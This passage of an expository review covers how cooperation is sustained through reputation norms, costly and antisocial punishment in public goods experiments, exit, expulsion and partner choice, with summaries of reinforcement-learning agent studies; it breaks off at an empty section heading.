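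A rule for judging donors can also take the donor's own previous reputation into account. Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa checked all 4,096 combinations of such a rule with a rule for deciding whom to help. They found that eight, now known as the leading eight, keep cooperation high and resist invasion by every other strategy. Simple standing and stern judging are two of them. All eight give a good reputation to anyone who helps a good recipient, so a player with a bad reputation can always regain a good one. They all give a bad reputation to anyone who refuses to help a good recipient, and they all let a good player refuse to help a bad one without losing their good reputation. They differ in whether a good player who helps a bad one keeps a good reputation, and in how they judge a bad player who meets another bad player.

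Ohtsuki and Iwasa assumed that everyone always agrees about everyone's reputation. The theory under that assumption is now nearly complete. In *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise*, Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase (2025) worked out which rules are evolutionarily stable when players make various kinds of error, and they also arrived at the leading eight.

### When observers disagree

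Excusing a justified defection depends on agreement about who deserved it. Suppose everyone uses simple standing, starts with a good reputation, and keeps a private record of the others. Carl helps someone, but Ann mistakes this for a refusal.

| Event | Ann's opinion | Ben's opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Carl helps someone | Carl is bad | Carl is good |
| Ann refuses Carl | Her refusal was justified | Ann is bad |
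| Ben refuses Ann | Ben is bad | His refusal was justified |

Everyone has followed the rule, but one misperception has led to two refusals, and onlookers who think well of Ann will now turn against Ben.

Stern judging is especially vulnerable because two observers who disagree about a recipient also disagree about the donor, whether the donor helps or refuses. Suppose two observers begin with identical opinions and see everything, but 5% of their observations are wrong. Once everybody has acted as a donor, they disagree about 9.5% of people. After ten such rounds they disagree about 44%, and the figure keeps rising towards 50%, the level expected if they formed their opinions by tossing coins. Under simple standing, observers who disagree about a recipient would disagree about the donor only after a refusal, because both approve of helping anyone.

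Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information*, tested all eight rules under these conditions. Players other than the donor and recipient saw each interaction with probability 0.9, and each observation had a 5% chance of being wrong. They first simulated two million interactions in fixed populations of 90, a third using one of the leading eight, a third ALLC and a third ALLD. Players using stern judging ended up with random opinions of everyone. Those using simple standing thought well of ALLD players 31% of the time, because that rule gives a good reputation to a bad player who refuses another bad player. A defector can therefore regain a good reputation by meeting another defector, which becomes easier as defectors become more common.

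Hilbe and colleagues then let populations of 50 evolve by imitating successful players, with b = 5c and rare mutations. The next table shows the judgements on which the eight rules differ and the long-run shares of each rule and ALLD, with ALLC making up the rest.

| Rule | Good player helps a bad one | Bad player helps a bad one | Bad player refuses a bad one | Share using the rule | Share playing ALLD |
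|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **L1** | Good | Good | Bad | 30.0% | 65.8% |
| **L2 (consistent standing)** | Bad | Good | Bad | 89.1% | 10.6% |
| **L3 (simple standing)** | Good | Good | Good | 0.5% | 99.4% |
| **L4** | Good | Bad | Good | 0.1% | 99.8% |
| **L5** | Bad | Good | Good | 0.5% | 99.5% |
| **L6 (stern judging)** | Bad | Bad | Good | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| **L7 (staying)** | Good | Bad | Bad | 24.4% | 70.1% |
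| **L8 (judging)** | Bad | Bad | Bad | 50.0% | 50.0% |

L3 to L6, the four rules that let a bad player regain a good reputation by refusing to help another bad player, almost disappeared. L8 survived only because its users came to see everyone as bad and so always defected. L1 and L7 went through the usual cycle with ALLC and ALLD.

Only consistent standing could compete with both, partly because it gives a bad reputation to a good player who helps a bad one, which keeps ALLC from spreading. But that judgement also spreads disagreements from one person to the next. *Local stability of cooperation in a continuous model of indirect reciprocity* (2021) identifies this judgement as the key factor in how fast the leading eight recover from a single disagreement. Consistent standing always recovers, but so slowly that further errors occur before it does. Even when everyone used it and saw every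 interaction, cooperation fell below 70% once more than 5% of observations were wrong.

These results come from a contest between only three strategies at a time, and cooperation could fare worse with more competitors. Hilbe and colleagues found that a mutant differing from consistent standing in a single judgement or action could sometimes invade it. Fujimoto and Ohtsuki (2023), in *Evolutionary stability of cooperation by the leading eight norms in indirect reciprocity*, developed a mathematical method for the same problem and also traced the differences in cooperation and stability to a few key judgements. On the other hand, cooperation could fare better among real people, because they often compare their opinions of one another and Hilbe and colleagues' players never do.

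### Restoring agreement

The most direct fix is a shared institution that assigns the reputations everyone uses. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* (2021) points out that work on public reputations in effect assumes such a central authority. The authority doesn't have to be right every time. If it wrongly gives Carl a bad reputation, he loses some help, but everyone understands why Ann refused him, so her reputation doesn't suffer.

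Gossip can lead people to agree about reputations without an authority. Kawakatsu, Kessinger and Plotkin (2023) modelled this process among people who begin with private opinions in *A mechanistic model of gossip, reputations, and cooperation*. Hilbe and colleagues also cite experimental evidence that gossip can change people's beliefs and align their behaviour even when they have all watched the same interaction.

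A third proposal is empathy, which here means judging Ann's refusal by her own opinion of Carl instead of the observer's. Ann then keeps her good reputation whenever she was following the rule in good faith. But observers can't easily tell what she really thought, and if they trust what donors say, a defector can escape blame by claiming to think badly of everyone.

Michel-Mata and colleagues note that all three repairs depend on trust in institutions, effective communication and empathy, which can fail. Other proposals make each person's private judgement less sensitive to a single error. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Quantitative social norms favor the evolution of cooperation* describes work that replaces the labels good and bad with numerical scores. Players help anyone whose score is above a threshold, so one misjudged act often doesn't move a person across it.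 *Cooperation and social organization depend on weighing private and public reputations* (2024) reports that players who combined their own experience with their friends' opinions could sustain large-scale cooperation.

### Look twice, forgive once

Michel-Mata and colleagues studied an especially simple version, in which an observer looks at several of a donor's acts before judging the donor. With two observations, a strict observer requires both acts to be good, while a tolerant one requires only one. The researchers call the tolerant rule "look twice, forgive once". They let it compete with ALLC and ALLD in a very large population where b = 5c, 2% of intended help failed, and observers misjudged 2% of acts.

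The tolerant rule was stable under both image scoring and stern judging, even with private reputations. Under image scoring, their equations show that if everyone is a discriminator and judges others on one act, only about 34% of players have a good reputation at any time, because refusals lead to more refusals. If they judge on two acts and forgive one refusal, about 99.8% have a good reputation. Michel-Mata and colleagues report a cooperation rate above 99.8% at this equilibrium. They evidently count intended help, since 2% of it fails. Judging strictly on several acts was worse than judging on one, because each extra observation is another chance to catch an isolated refusal.

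Under stern judging, the tolerant rule cannot spread when almost everyone defects. Opinions are then so unreliable that some defectors look good and receive help they never return. Once there are enough discriminators, they agree about more people and can more easily tell a defector's refusals from justified ones.

When Michel-Mata and colleagues let the number of observations evolve, populations usually settled on the minimum of two, even though the model didn't penalize looking more often. Players who look more often judge more accurately and so think well of more players. Others can exploit this by occasionally refusing to help without losing their reputation.

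The same leniency leaves a small opening for exploitation. Suppose a population uses image scoring, looks twice and forgives once, with b = 5, c = 1 and no errors. A player who refuses one request in ten at random saves 0.1 points per request received. An observer sees two refusals only 1% of the time, so the player loses 0.05 points of help, for a net gain of 0.05. Michel-Mata and colleagues found that strategies that cooperate at random can invade when everyone uses the tolerant rule. A mixture of tolerant and strict discriminators can resist them.

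The rule also worked when some players used image scoring and others used stern judging, with cooperation above 97.5% in populations of discriminators. Image scoring and stern judging call for the same treatment of a good recipient, and a second look gives players who disagree about someone another chance to agree.

### Do people excuse a justified refusal?

In practice, Ann's reputation depends on whether onlookers care whom she refused. *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions* (2016) explains that the first experiments on indirect reciprocity were compatible with both image scoring and standing. Manfred Milinski and colleagues therefore designed one in 2001 to separate them. Each group included a player secretly instructed never to help anyone. If people used standing, they would not think less of others for refusing this player, but their behaviour fitted image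 scoring better.

In later experiments, people paid more attention to the reasons for a refusal. Bolton, Katok and Ockenfels (2005) told some donors what the recipient had last done, which raised cooperation when helping was expensive. Also telling them the reputation of the recipient's previous partner raised it further. Swakman and colleagues (2016) found that people sought out second-order information and used it when deciding whom to help. Hilbe and colleagues cite the same study as evidence that some people always defect, some always cooperate and others follow more sophisticated rules. Effort may explain part of the conflict with Milinski's result, since remembering that Ann refused someone is much easier than remembering whom she refused and what that person had done.

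The most detailed evidence suggests that people excuse a justified refusal without admiring it. In the experiment in *Gradual reputation dynamics evolve and sustain cooperation in indirect reciprocity* (2025), donors could have a good, neutral or bad reputation. Helping anyone raised a donor's reputation by one level. Refusing generally lowered it by one level, but refusing a recipient with a bad reputation did not change it. *Justified defection is neither justified nor unjustified in indirect reciprocity* (2020) reports a similarly neutral verdict.

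Image scoring does not describe these participants, because they did not think worse of Ann for refusing to help Dan. Stern judging does not either, because they approved of people who helped him. Of the leading eight, L1 comes closest, since it approves of all helping and leaves a player's reputation unchanged after the player refuses to help a bad recipient. L1 lasted better than most in Hilbe and colleagues' simulations, but ALLC could still invade, as expected, because L1 always gives unconditional helpers good reputations.

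The value of second-order information also depends on whether people can choose their partners. In the simulations in *Partner Choice Drives the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity* (2015), standing produced 85% cooperation when the program assigned partners. When players could choose their own, standing and image scoring both produced 96%, so tracking whether a refusal was justified no longer increased cooperation.

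## Paying to punish in public goods experiments

Ann could refuse to help Dan because her help went to one person. In many cooperative tasks, people can't withhold help from just one person. If a village shares an irrigation channel, a farmer who stops maintaining it harms everyone who uses the water, including neighbours who did their share. Economists study such problems with the public goods game.

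### Why withholding is a blunt response

In the standard version, four players each get 20 tokens and decide how many to put into a group project. Every token in the project pays 0.4 tokens to each of the four, whether or not they contributed. A player who contributes g tokens earns

20 − g + 0.4 × (total contributions).

A player therefore loses 0.6 for each token they contribute, while the other three players gain 1.2 in total. The table shows a player's earnings when everyone contributes either all 20 tokens or none.

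| Other players who contribute | Player contributes 20 | Player contributes 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 32 | 44 |
| 2 | 24 | 36 |
| 1 | 16 | 28 |
| 0 | 8 | 20 |

A player always earns 12 tokens more by contributing nothing than by contributing, but in a group of four, each player gets 32 tokens if all contribute and only 20 if all are free riders (people who share the benefits without contributing).

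Suppose Ann, Ben and Carl contribute everything and Dan contributes nothing. Dan earns 44 tokens and the others earn 24 each. If Ann responds by contributing nothing, Dan, Ben and Carl each lose 8 tokens, so two-thirds of the harm falls on people who cooperated. Ben and Carl may then stop contributing as well. If both do, they and Ann earn 20 each, less than the 24 they earned when only Dan contributed nothing.

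The four could agree to contribute only as long as everyone does. Dan would then gain 12 tokens once by free-riding and lose 12 in every later round, which deters him if the chance of another round is at least one half. But one stubborn free rider, or one mistake, would end cooperation for everybody.

Cooperation therefore depends heavily on how much free-riding conditional cooperators tolerate. Zhao, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of cooperation in a bimodal mixture of conditional cooperators*, simulated 10,000 players on a grid, each playing the Prisoner's Dilemma with four neighbours. Some players learned by trial and error, and they cooperated about 47% of the time when no conditional cooperators were present. The rest were conditional cooperators, who cooperated only if enough of their neighbours had just done so. Adding more of them raised cooperation if they required no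 more than two cooperating neighbours, but lowered it if they required all four. If they required three, cooperation peaked when they made up about 30% of the population. Above that share, too many of them were next to each other, and they kept defecting on one another.

### Adding a way to punish

*Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (Fehr and Gächter, 1999) cites a survey of 12 public goods experiments in which people could respond to free riders only by contributing less. Average contributions began at 40% to 60% of the tokens, but in the final period 73% of the 1,042 participants contributed nothing.

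They then tested a more targeted response with 112 students, who played ten periods with punishment and ten without. Some stayed in the same group of four, while others joined a new group every period. In the punishment condition, players saw what each member had contributed and could then assign each of the others up to ten punishment points. Each point took away a tenth of the target's earnings for that period. One point cost the punisher 1 token, and ten points cost 30. Everyone knew when the game would end, so if all players had cared only about money and known this about each other, nobody would have punished or contributed.

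| | Same group, no punishment | Same group, punishment | New groups, no punishment | New groups, punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average contribution, all periods | 7.5 | 17.0 | 3.7 | 11.5 |
| Average contribution, last period | 3.2 | 18.2 | 1.9 | 12.3 |
| Share contributing nothing, last period | 53% | 0% | 75% | 8% |

Contributions rose as soon as punishment became available and fell as soon as it was removed, whichever condition came first. Players mostly punished those who gave less than the others, and the less someone gave, the more they were punished. In the fixed groups, someone who contributed 14 to 20 tokens less than the others' average lost about two-thirds of that period's earnings. Players punished for contributing less than all their tokens gave more in the next period 89% of the time, by 4.6 tokens on average.

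In the fixed groups, people might have punished to raise their own later earnings. That motive can't explain why Fehr and Gächter found a similar pattern of punishment in extra sessions where no two people met twice. Anger seems a better explanation. When they asked 33 other people how they would feel about someone who gave 2 tokens while the rest gave 14 to 18, the median answer was 6 on a seven-point scale of anger and annoyance. The median fell to 4 when the rest had given only 3 to 7. The situations were imagined, but the answers match what players punished.

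Punishment also reduces the earnings of both the punisher and the punished. In the first period, groups with punishment earned about 40% less than groups without it. Fixed groups with punishment were earning more than those without it by the fourth period, and about 20% more by the tenth, because contributions had risen and people punished less. Groups whose members changed took nine periods to get ahead and finished only about 10% ahead.

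### The free riders who contribute

Punishers pay for the punishment themselves. *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter, 2008) used a version in which each token a punisher spends takes 3 from the target. Suppose Ann, Ben and Carl each spend 2 tokens punishing Dan. He loses 18 and ends the round with 26, less than the 32 he would have earned by contributing. Each punisher ends with 22.

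If Ann leaves the punishing to Ben and Carl, she keeps her 24 tokens. Dan then loses only 12 and ends with 32, so free-riding no longer lowers his earnings. Ann's choice is an example of second-order free-riding, which means cooperating but leaving others to pay for punishing defectors.

Unconditional cooperators are a bigger problem in the public goods game than in the two-player game. TFT earned more than ALLC when defectors were present, because withdrawing cooperation saved it points. Punishers give up points to punish, so ALLC earns more than they do within a group whenever there is someone to punish. When there isn't, the two earn the same, and ALLC can spread by drift. A group with punishers may still do better than a group without them, but nothing described so far rewards the punishers within their group.

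People punish more readily than this reasoning predicts. *Dispositional free riders do not free ride on punishment* (2018) reports that people who free-ride on contributions don't leave punishment to others. Counting only willing contributors may therefore underestimate how many people are willing to punish.

### Punishing people who contributed

Some volunteers punish people who contributed at least as much as they did themselves. Herrmann and colleagues, who call this antisocial punishment, ran the same experiment with 1,120 undergraduates in 16 cities. Fixed groups played ten periods under each condition. The table shows average contributions in half of the cities, starting with the one where antisocial punishment was heaviest.

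| City | Rank for antisocial punishment | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muscat | 1 | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Athens | 2 | 6.4 | 5.7 |
| Riyadh | 3 | 7.6 | 6.9 |
| Samara | 4 | 9.7 | 11.7 |
| Seoul | 7 | 7.9 | 14.7 |
| Copenhagen | 9 | 11.5 | 17.7 |
| Melbourne | 15 | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Boston | 16 | 9.3 | 18.0 |

Without punishment, Melbourne had the lowest contributions of the 16 cities. Punishment nearly tripled them there but made no difference in Muscat. In five cities, punishment did not produce a statistically significant increase, although earlier experiments of this kind in the United States and Western Europe had always found one. Across cities, the rank correlation between antisocial punishment and contributions was −0.90.

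Punishment of contributors, called antisocial punishment, varied much more between cities than punishment of free riders did. Across individual groups, contributions were 1.3 to 2.2 tokens lower for each extra point of antisocial punishment, but only about half a token higher for each extra point of punishment for free riders.

Revenge is the explanation for antisocial punishment with the most direct support. People who had been punished more in one period did more antisocial punishing in the next. They didn't know who had punished them, but high contributors were the obvious suspects. Some people may also have wanted to finish ahead of the others, which they could do by punishing anyone, since punishment took three times as much from the target as from the punisher. Others may resent contributors who make them look bad, or dislike anyone who differs from the group. And people who punish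 someone for contributing the same modest amount as they did may want everybody to give more.

Herrmann and colleagues also found more antisocial punishment in countries where the rule of law was weaker and where people were readier to excuse tax evasion, benefit fraud and fare dodging. These correlations across 16 groups of students can't establish a cause. Contributions in the cities that later used more antisocial punishment were already lower in the first period, before anyone had been punished, so the punishment itself can't fully explain the gap. According to National Geographic's *Punishing slackers and do-gooders*, the economist Herbert Gintis linked low antisocial punishment to democracy, but China doesn't fit, since Chengdu had relatively little antisocial punishment.

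*Costly Punishment Across Human Societies* tested 1,762 adults from 15 populations in two bargaining and punishment games and found that people in several of them were willing to punish excessive generosity, so this behaviour is not confined to students or to public goods games. Across experiments in 18 societies, punishment has raised cooperation more where people generally trust one another.

### When the target can hit back

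In these experiments, people who were punished could only guess who had punished them. The economist Nikos Nikiforakis added a stage in which they could punish back. Cooperators then became less willing to punish free riders, contributions collapsed, and groups earned less than groups with no punishment at all. Outside the laboratory, people often know who punished them, so retaliation is a serious objection to relying on individual punishers. A feud also does more damage than the echo between two TFT players, because with the payoffs above, every token spent on punishment destroys four.

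Punishment can also be wasteful between two people. In one experiment, players in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma could pay 1 unit to make their partner lose 4. This option increased cooperation but not average earnings, and the highest earners tended not to punish. With a single partner, withdrawing cooperation already penalizes the right person and saves the player points, so there is little reason to pay for a harsher response. A member of a group has no such alternative, other than leaving or expelling the free rider, so we can learn little about public goods games from this result.

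Whether punishment wastes more than it gains also depends on how long people play. Simon Gächter, Elke Renner and Martin Sefton compared games of 10 and 50 periods. In the long game, groups that could punish earned more than groups that couldn't, because contributions stayed high and people rarely had to punish. Fehr and Gächter also saw gains in their later periods. But a longer game helps only if contributions rise. Where antisocial punishment keeps them low, as it seems to have done in Athens, more periods might just mean more punishment.

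### Who punishes the non-punishers?

The obvious remedy for second-order free-riding is to punish people who fail to punish. In *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation*, Dasgupta and Musolesi (2023) point out that this leads to a regress, because someone then has to punish those who fail to punish the non-punishers.

A punishment fund avoids part of this problem. In experiments that Toshio Yamagishi published in 1986, group members could pay into a fund that fined the lowest contributor. The fund is itself a public good, so people can free-ride on it too. In a model by Karl Sigmund and colleagues (2010), players pay in before the game starts. Dasgupta and Musolesi explain that this exposes second-order free riders even when everyone contributes to the main project. If the fund also fines those who don't pay in, ALLC can therefore no longer spread by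 drift in a population of punishers.

The drawback of a punishment fund is that members pay even when there is nobody to punish. If each pays 2 tokens a round, each of four full contributors earns 30 tokens instead of 32, whereas individual punishers pay nothing in a round without free riders. But a fund with a fixed rule for whom to fine leaves less room for revenge. Herrmann and colleagues suggest that the damage from antisocial punishment helps explain why modern states discourage revenge and do the punishing themselves.

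Another proposal connects the public goods game to the helping game of the previous section. If Ann never punishes, Ben can refuse to help her the next time she needs it. Refusing leaves him with more than helping would, so he doesn't need a further reward for enforcing the rule, and the regress stops. But onlookers have to know that Ann failed to punish and accept this as a good reason for refusing her. Whether she punished is harder to observe than whether she contributed, and disagreement about it could spread in the same way as disagreement about who deserved help.

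### Punishment among learning agents

Dasgupta and Musolesi tested whether reputation and choice of partner would make punishment worthwhile for artificial agents. Their agents used reinforcement learning, adjusting their behaviour by trial and error to gain more reward. Five agents played the two-player Prisoner's Dilemma for 2,000 episodes of ten rounds each. After each round, agents could punish their own partner (direct punishment), a player in another game (third-party punishment), or both, depending on the experiment. In half of the main experiments, agents also chose their partners by public reputation. An agent's reputation rose when it cooperated or punished a defector, and fell when it defected or punished a cooperator.

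An agent that punished another lost 10 points, while its target lost only 3. Any agent that had punished a defector then received a reward. With a reward of 7 points, the punisher still lost 3 overall, and with a reward of 12 it gained 2.

When agents lost points by punishing defectors, they didn't learn to punish, and every population ended in defection, even those that could choose partners by reputation. When punishing brought a profit, every population reached high levels of cooperation. A good reputation didn't make up for the points punishers lost, which is evidence against relying on it to solve second-order free-riding among learners of this kind. Making punishment profitable doesn't solve the problem either, because it assumes that someone outside the population supplies the profit.

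In a separate test, Dasgupta and Musolesi removed both punishment and partner selection. The agents could still cooperate conditionally, by reacting to past moves and to each other's reputations, but they all ended up defecting. Because the test removed two mechanisms at once, it can't show how much each contributed. The populations that could choose partners but never learned to punish suggest that partner selection alone would not have been enough.

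When punishment was profitable, the results also depended on the kind of punishment. Populations with both kinds cooperated the most and got there fastest, but had the lowest total reward because they had twice as many chances to punish and never stopped punishing cooperators. Populations with only direct punishment often punished cooperators at first, then learned to punish only defectors. Since most agents were cooperating by then, they seldom punished at all. These populations earned the most, although they cooperated somewhat less than the others, with roughly a tenth of agents still defecting in one set of runs.

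Giving the agents more information sometimes made cooperation worse. Populations moved towards defection when agents could see reputations while deciding whether to punish, and did better when agents judged only what the players had just done.

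## Leaving, excluding and choosing partners

Punishers give something up to make a defector worse off. Where people can choose whom they deal with, Ann can give up less by leaving Dan than by punishing him. Leaving ends her losses, and he then has to find someone else to exploit.

### Leaving after a defection

The simplest exit strategy cooperates with every new partner, stays while the partner cooperates, and leaves after the first defection. Schuessler (1989), in *Exit Threats and Cooperation under Anonymity*, had strategies compete in a Prisoner's Dilemma that players could leave after any round. The strategies had no memory, players had no reputations, and nobody could trace a defector who had moved on. Cooperation could still emerge, and Schuessler concluded that it is much more robust than most game theorists and sociologists had realized. The EdK-Group, in *Exit, Anonymity and the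 Chances of Egoistical Cooperation*, extended this result to more strategies, including some that stay with defectors and try to improve them.

For example, suppose a population contains only players who use this exit strategy and hit-and-run defectors, who cheat each partner once and move on. Payoffs are the usual ones, a pair of cooperators has a 10% chance of breaking up after each round for outside reasons, and everyone without a partner immediately gets a random new one. The first defector earns 5 points a round while the cooperators earn 3, so defection spreads. But defectors look for a new partner every round, whereas most cooperators already have one. By the time defectors make up 24% of the population, they make up 60% of the players looking for a partner, so they mostly meet each other. Both types then average about 2.6 points a round, and defection stops spreading. *Opting out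 against defection leads to stable coexistence with cooperation* reports the same kind of mixture. In the example, cooperators must make up about 11% of the population to start spreading.

Aktipis found a similar pattern in her 2004 model of Walk Away, a strategy of leaving partners who defect. Pairs of cooperators last longer than pairs that include an exploiter, and exploiters spend more time alone.

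Ann could also stay with Dan and defect, as TFT would. Graser, Fujiwara-Greve and colleagues (2025) compared the two responses in *Repeated games with partner choice*. When defectors are rare, staying suppresses them better, because leaving frees them to exploit others. As they become more common, leaving works better, for the reason in the example. Ann herself does better by staying only if her next partner is very likely to be another defector. Graser and colleagues proved that, among the strategies they compared, staying is better for the individual only in populations where defection is already taking over.

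### Exploiting each newcomer once

Leaving limits each victim's loss to one bad round, but it doesn't penalize a defector who can easily find new partners. If Dan cheats Ann, then Ben, then Carl, he gets 5 points every time, as much as he would from ALLC. *Voluntarily Separable Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara, 2008) uses this argument to prove that if players can leave and new partners know nothing about their past, there is no equilibrium where everyone cooperates from the first round. TFT is therefore no longer an equilibrium, however long relationships could last.

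The argument fails if news travels fast enough. Suppose a share h of Dan's new partners have heard about him and defect too. He then averages 5 − 4h points, which is less than the 3 points from steady cooperation if more than half of them have heard. In a model of large groups, Sugaya and Wolitzky found that when a few members never cooperate, cooperation among the rest depends on communication.

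### Starting small

Without such news, the usual remedy is to make new relationships less rewarding than established ones. Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara study a strategy that defects for a fixed number of rounds, leaving if its partner does anything other than defect during them, and then cooperates for as long as its partner does. They call the opening rounds trust-building, although the trust comes from both players staying. A hit-and-run defector must go through these rounds with each new partner before cheating. The table shows average points per round with the usual payoffs and w = 0.9.

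| Opening rounds of defection | Players who follow the strategy | Hit-and-run defector |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 5.00 |
| 1 | 2.80 | 2.89 |
| 2 | 2.62 | 2.20 |

One opening round is not enough at any value of w, because a defector who alternates between earning 1 point and 5 does slightly better than the players who cooperate from the second round on. Two opening rounds are enough if w is above about 0.62.

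A player in an established partnership can expect 30 more points over ten rounds. Cheating brings 5 points immediately, followed by an expected nine rounds at the average for the whole population. If that average were above 25/9, or about 2.78, players would cheat and leave.

Honest players lose points too. With two opening rounds, the expected total from a partnership falls from 30 points to 26.2, and a player whose partner leaves for outside reasons has to go through those rounds again.

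The risk of meeting an uncooperative partner can reduce this loss. Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara show that a mixed population can do better than one in which everyone waits equally long. In one of their examples, about 88% of players cooperate immediately, while the rest wait one round and exploit them. The risk of meeting an exploiter makes a good partner worth keeping, so most players can cooperate without waiting. *Cooperation in Community Interaction Without Information Flows* (Ghosh and Ray, 1996) reaches a similar conclusion about short-sighted people who never cooperate. Their presence makes it harder to start a new relationship, which allows the others to cooperate after an initial test.

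Even weak information can help. *Voluntarily Separable Prisoner's Dilemma with Reference Letters* lets players write a letter for a departing partner once they have begun to cooperate. Nobody can verify the letter's contents, but its existence alone shortens the opening phase.

Players can also start with lower stakes instead of defecting. *Separating trust from cooperation in a dynamic relationship* reports experiments in which people decided separately how much to entrust to a partner and whether to cooperate. Cooperation was higher than in comparable standard games and sometimes averaged about 95%.

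Graser and colleagues found that the option to leave increased cooperation overall in their simulations, even though it rules out full cooperation from the start. They simulated populations of 100 players whose strategies could mutate freely, with and without this option. Averaged over the benefit-cost ratios and relationship lengths they tried, cooperation was 42% higher when players could leave. The exact figure depends on the range they chose, but cooperation was not lower at any combination.

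Leaving gives populations another way out of defection. A strategy that defects and leaves earns the same as ALLD (always defect) when everyone defects, so it can spread by drift. It can then be invaded by a strategy that defects once, stays, and then cooperates if the partner has stayed too. Unlike the route through suspicious tit for tat, this one works even when relationships are short.

### Choosing partners in experiments

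These models assign new partners at random. In many experiments, people instead choose which partners in their network to keep. In *Prosocial Orientation Alters Network Dynamics and Fosters Cooperation*, Melamed, Simpson and Harrell (2017) note that letting people change partners has increased cooperation. But they add that earlier results could mean either that selfish people cooperate to attract and keep good partners, or that people who already prefer to cooperate find one another.

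*Contagion of Cooperation in Static and Fluid Social Networks* offers some support for the first explanation. In relatively fixed networks, people copied both cooperation and selfishness from their neighbours. In more changeable ones, selfishness still spread, but people were fairly likely to switch to cooperation whatever their neighbours did. That makes sense if they were trying to attract new partners rather than repay existing ones.

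The freedom to choose partners seems to matter more than the shape of the network. In *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments* (Suri and Watts, 2011), groups of 24 people played a public goods game on five fixed networks, ranging from separate cliques to random links. Average contributions did not differ significantly across the networks.

Moving away from neighbours is not enough either. *Short-Range Mobility and the Evolution of Cooperation* (Antonioni, Tomassini and Sánchez, 2015) let people move around a grid and found no noticeable effect on cooperation. Clusters of cooperators formed but broke up within a few rounds, as those at the edges stopped tolerating cheating. This is a problem for models such as Walk Away. A player who moves to another part of a grid can't choose who is already there or who will follow.

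### Voting to expel a free rider

Groups have the same problem when anyone can join. In an experiment by Ehrhart and Keser, people could join any group they liked. According to *Cooperation under the threat of expulsion in a public goods experiment* (Cinyabuguma, Page and Putterman, 2005), this left cooperators with no protection from free riders, and little cooperation lasted.

Cinyabuguma and colleagues tested expulsion in a public goods game that Brown University undergraduates played in groups of 16 for 15 periods. Each player received 10 experimental dollars a period, and every dollar contributed paid 0.2 dollars to each member. In the expulsion condition, players saw everyone's contributions after each period except the last and could then vote to remove people. If at least half the group voted against someone, that person moved permanently to a second group, where players received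 only 5 dollars a period. Each successful vote cost the voter 25 cents.

Half of the 128 participants played first without expulsion and then with it. The others played with it twice.

| | No expulsion | Expulsion, after playing without it | Expulsion, first time | Expulsion, second time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution in period 1 | 67% | 83% | 87% | 95% |
| Contribution later | 8% in period 15 | 98% in period 12 | 90–94% in periods 3–14 | 100% in periods 10–13 |
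| Average number expelled | – | 4.5 | 2.25 | 1.25 |

The contribution figures cover only people still in the original group, but contributions were also significantly higher when Cinyabuguma and colleagues counted expelled members as well, and earnings rose too.

Expulsion was a severe threat. In a group where everyone else contributes everything, a free rider earns 40 dollars in a period, compared with 32 for contributing everything too. If expelled to a group where nobody contributes, the free rider earns 5. The smaller allowance accounts for 5 dollars of that loss, and most of the rest comes from no longer sharing in others' contributions.

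Expulsion also targeted low contributors more accurately than the individual punishment described earlier. A few people voted against high contributors, but groups expelled only the lowest contributor, or the lowest and next lowest together. Requiring half the group to agree probably limited the effect of personal grudges. As with punishment, some people enforced a standard they didn't meet. Low contributors cast more votes against other low contributors than high contributors did.

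Expelling someone can also hurt those who remain. Most of the people expelled had contributed something in that period, just over 6 dollars on average, which was worth 1.20 to each of the other members. *Cooperation in a Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma with Ostracism* (1989) points out that this loss can make a threat of expulsion hard to believe, but shows that the threat can still sustain cooperation.

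### When generosity attracts partners

If people choose their partners, cooperating can benefit the helper even when the recipient never reciprocates. *Why humans might help strangers* explains that choosers don't need to give a helper anything in return, because entering a productive partnership with the helper can be reward enough. People may then compete to look more generous than others, which biologists call competitive altruism.

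In the usual game, a lasting cooperative partnership is worth about 20 points more than one in which both players defect. Roughly, then, giving away 1 point in public only has to raise the chance of getting a cooperative partnership by more than five percentage points to produce a net gain on average.

Partner choice weakens the case against unconditional cooperation, because an agent known to cooperate with everyone is an attractive partner. Such an agent also attracts defectors, so its generosity benefits it only if enough of those it attracts intend to cooperate, or if it can turn the defectors away.

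### Learning agents that choose partners

Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi (2019), in *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems*, saw both effects among artificial agents trained only to maximize their own reward. Before every round, each agent saw what every other agent had done in its last game, then chose a partner, who could not refuse. The payoffs were 4 for exploiting a cooperator, 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating with a defector.

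With random partners, the agents quickly learned to defect and never stopped. With partner selection, they went through four phases:

- At first they hadn't learned to choose well, so cooperating attracted nobody and almost all of them defected.
- From about episode 2,500, they chose partners who had cooperated, mostly to exploit them. Unconditional cooperators were the most popular partners but earned no more than others.
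- From about episode 5,000, more agents learned to defect against partners who had just defected, and exploitation fell.
- After about 15,000 episodes, most agents played TFT and most games ended in mutual cooperation.

Because partners changed from round to round, TFT here meant copying what a partner had done to someone else. Like image scoring, this rule did not distinguish retaliation from unprovoked defection, so agents that had just retaliated against a defector attracted fewer partners in the next round. Unconditional cooperators were second-order free riders who avoided this penalty and earned the most once TFT had become common. Anastassacos and colleagues conclude that cooperation would not have emerged without the agents that retaliated.

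The result also depended on how often agents tried random moves. More experimentation got them through the phases faster but left them cooperating less. Agents that experimented too little never reached cooperation, even with twice as many episodes.

Choosing partners by reputation worked less well in Dasgupta and Musolesi's experiments, described earlier, where it did not prevent defection when punishing lowered an agent's reward. This may be because each choice committed both agents to ten rounds instead of one, so a defector could keep exploiting a partner it had chosen. The studies also differed in the number of agents and in what the agents knew, so we can't establish the cause by comparing them.

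### Mistakes, captive partners and new identities

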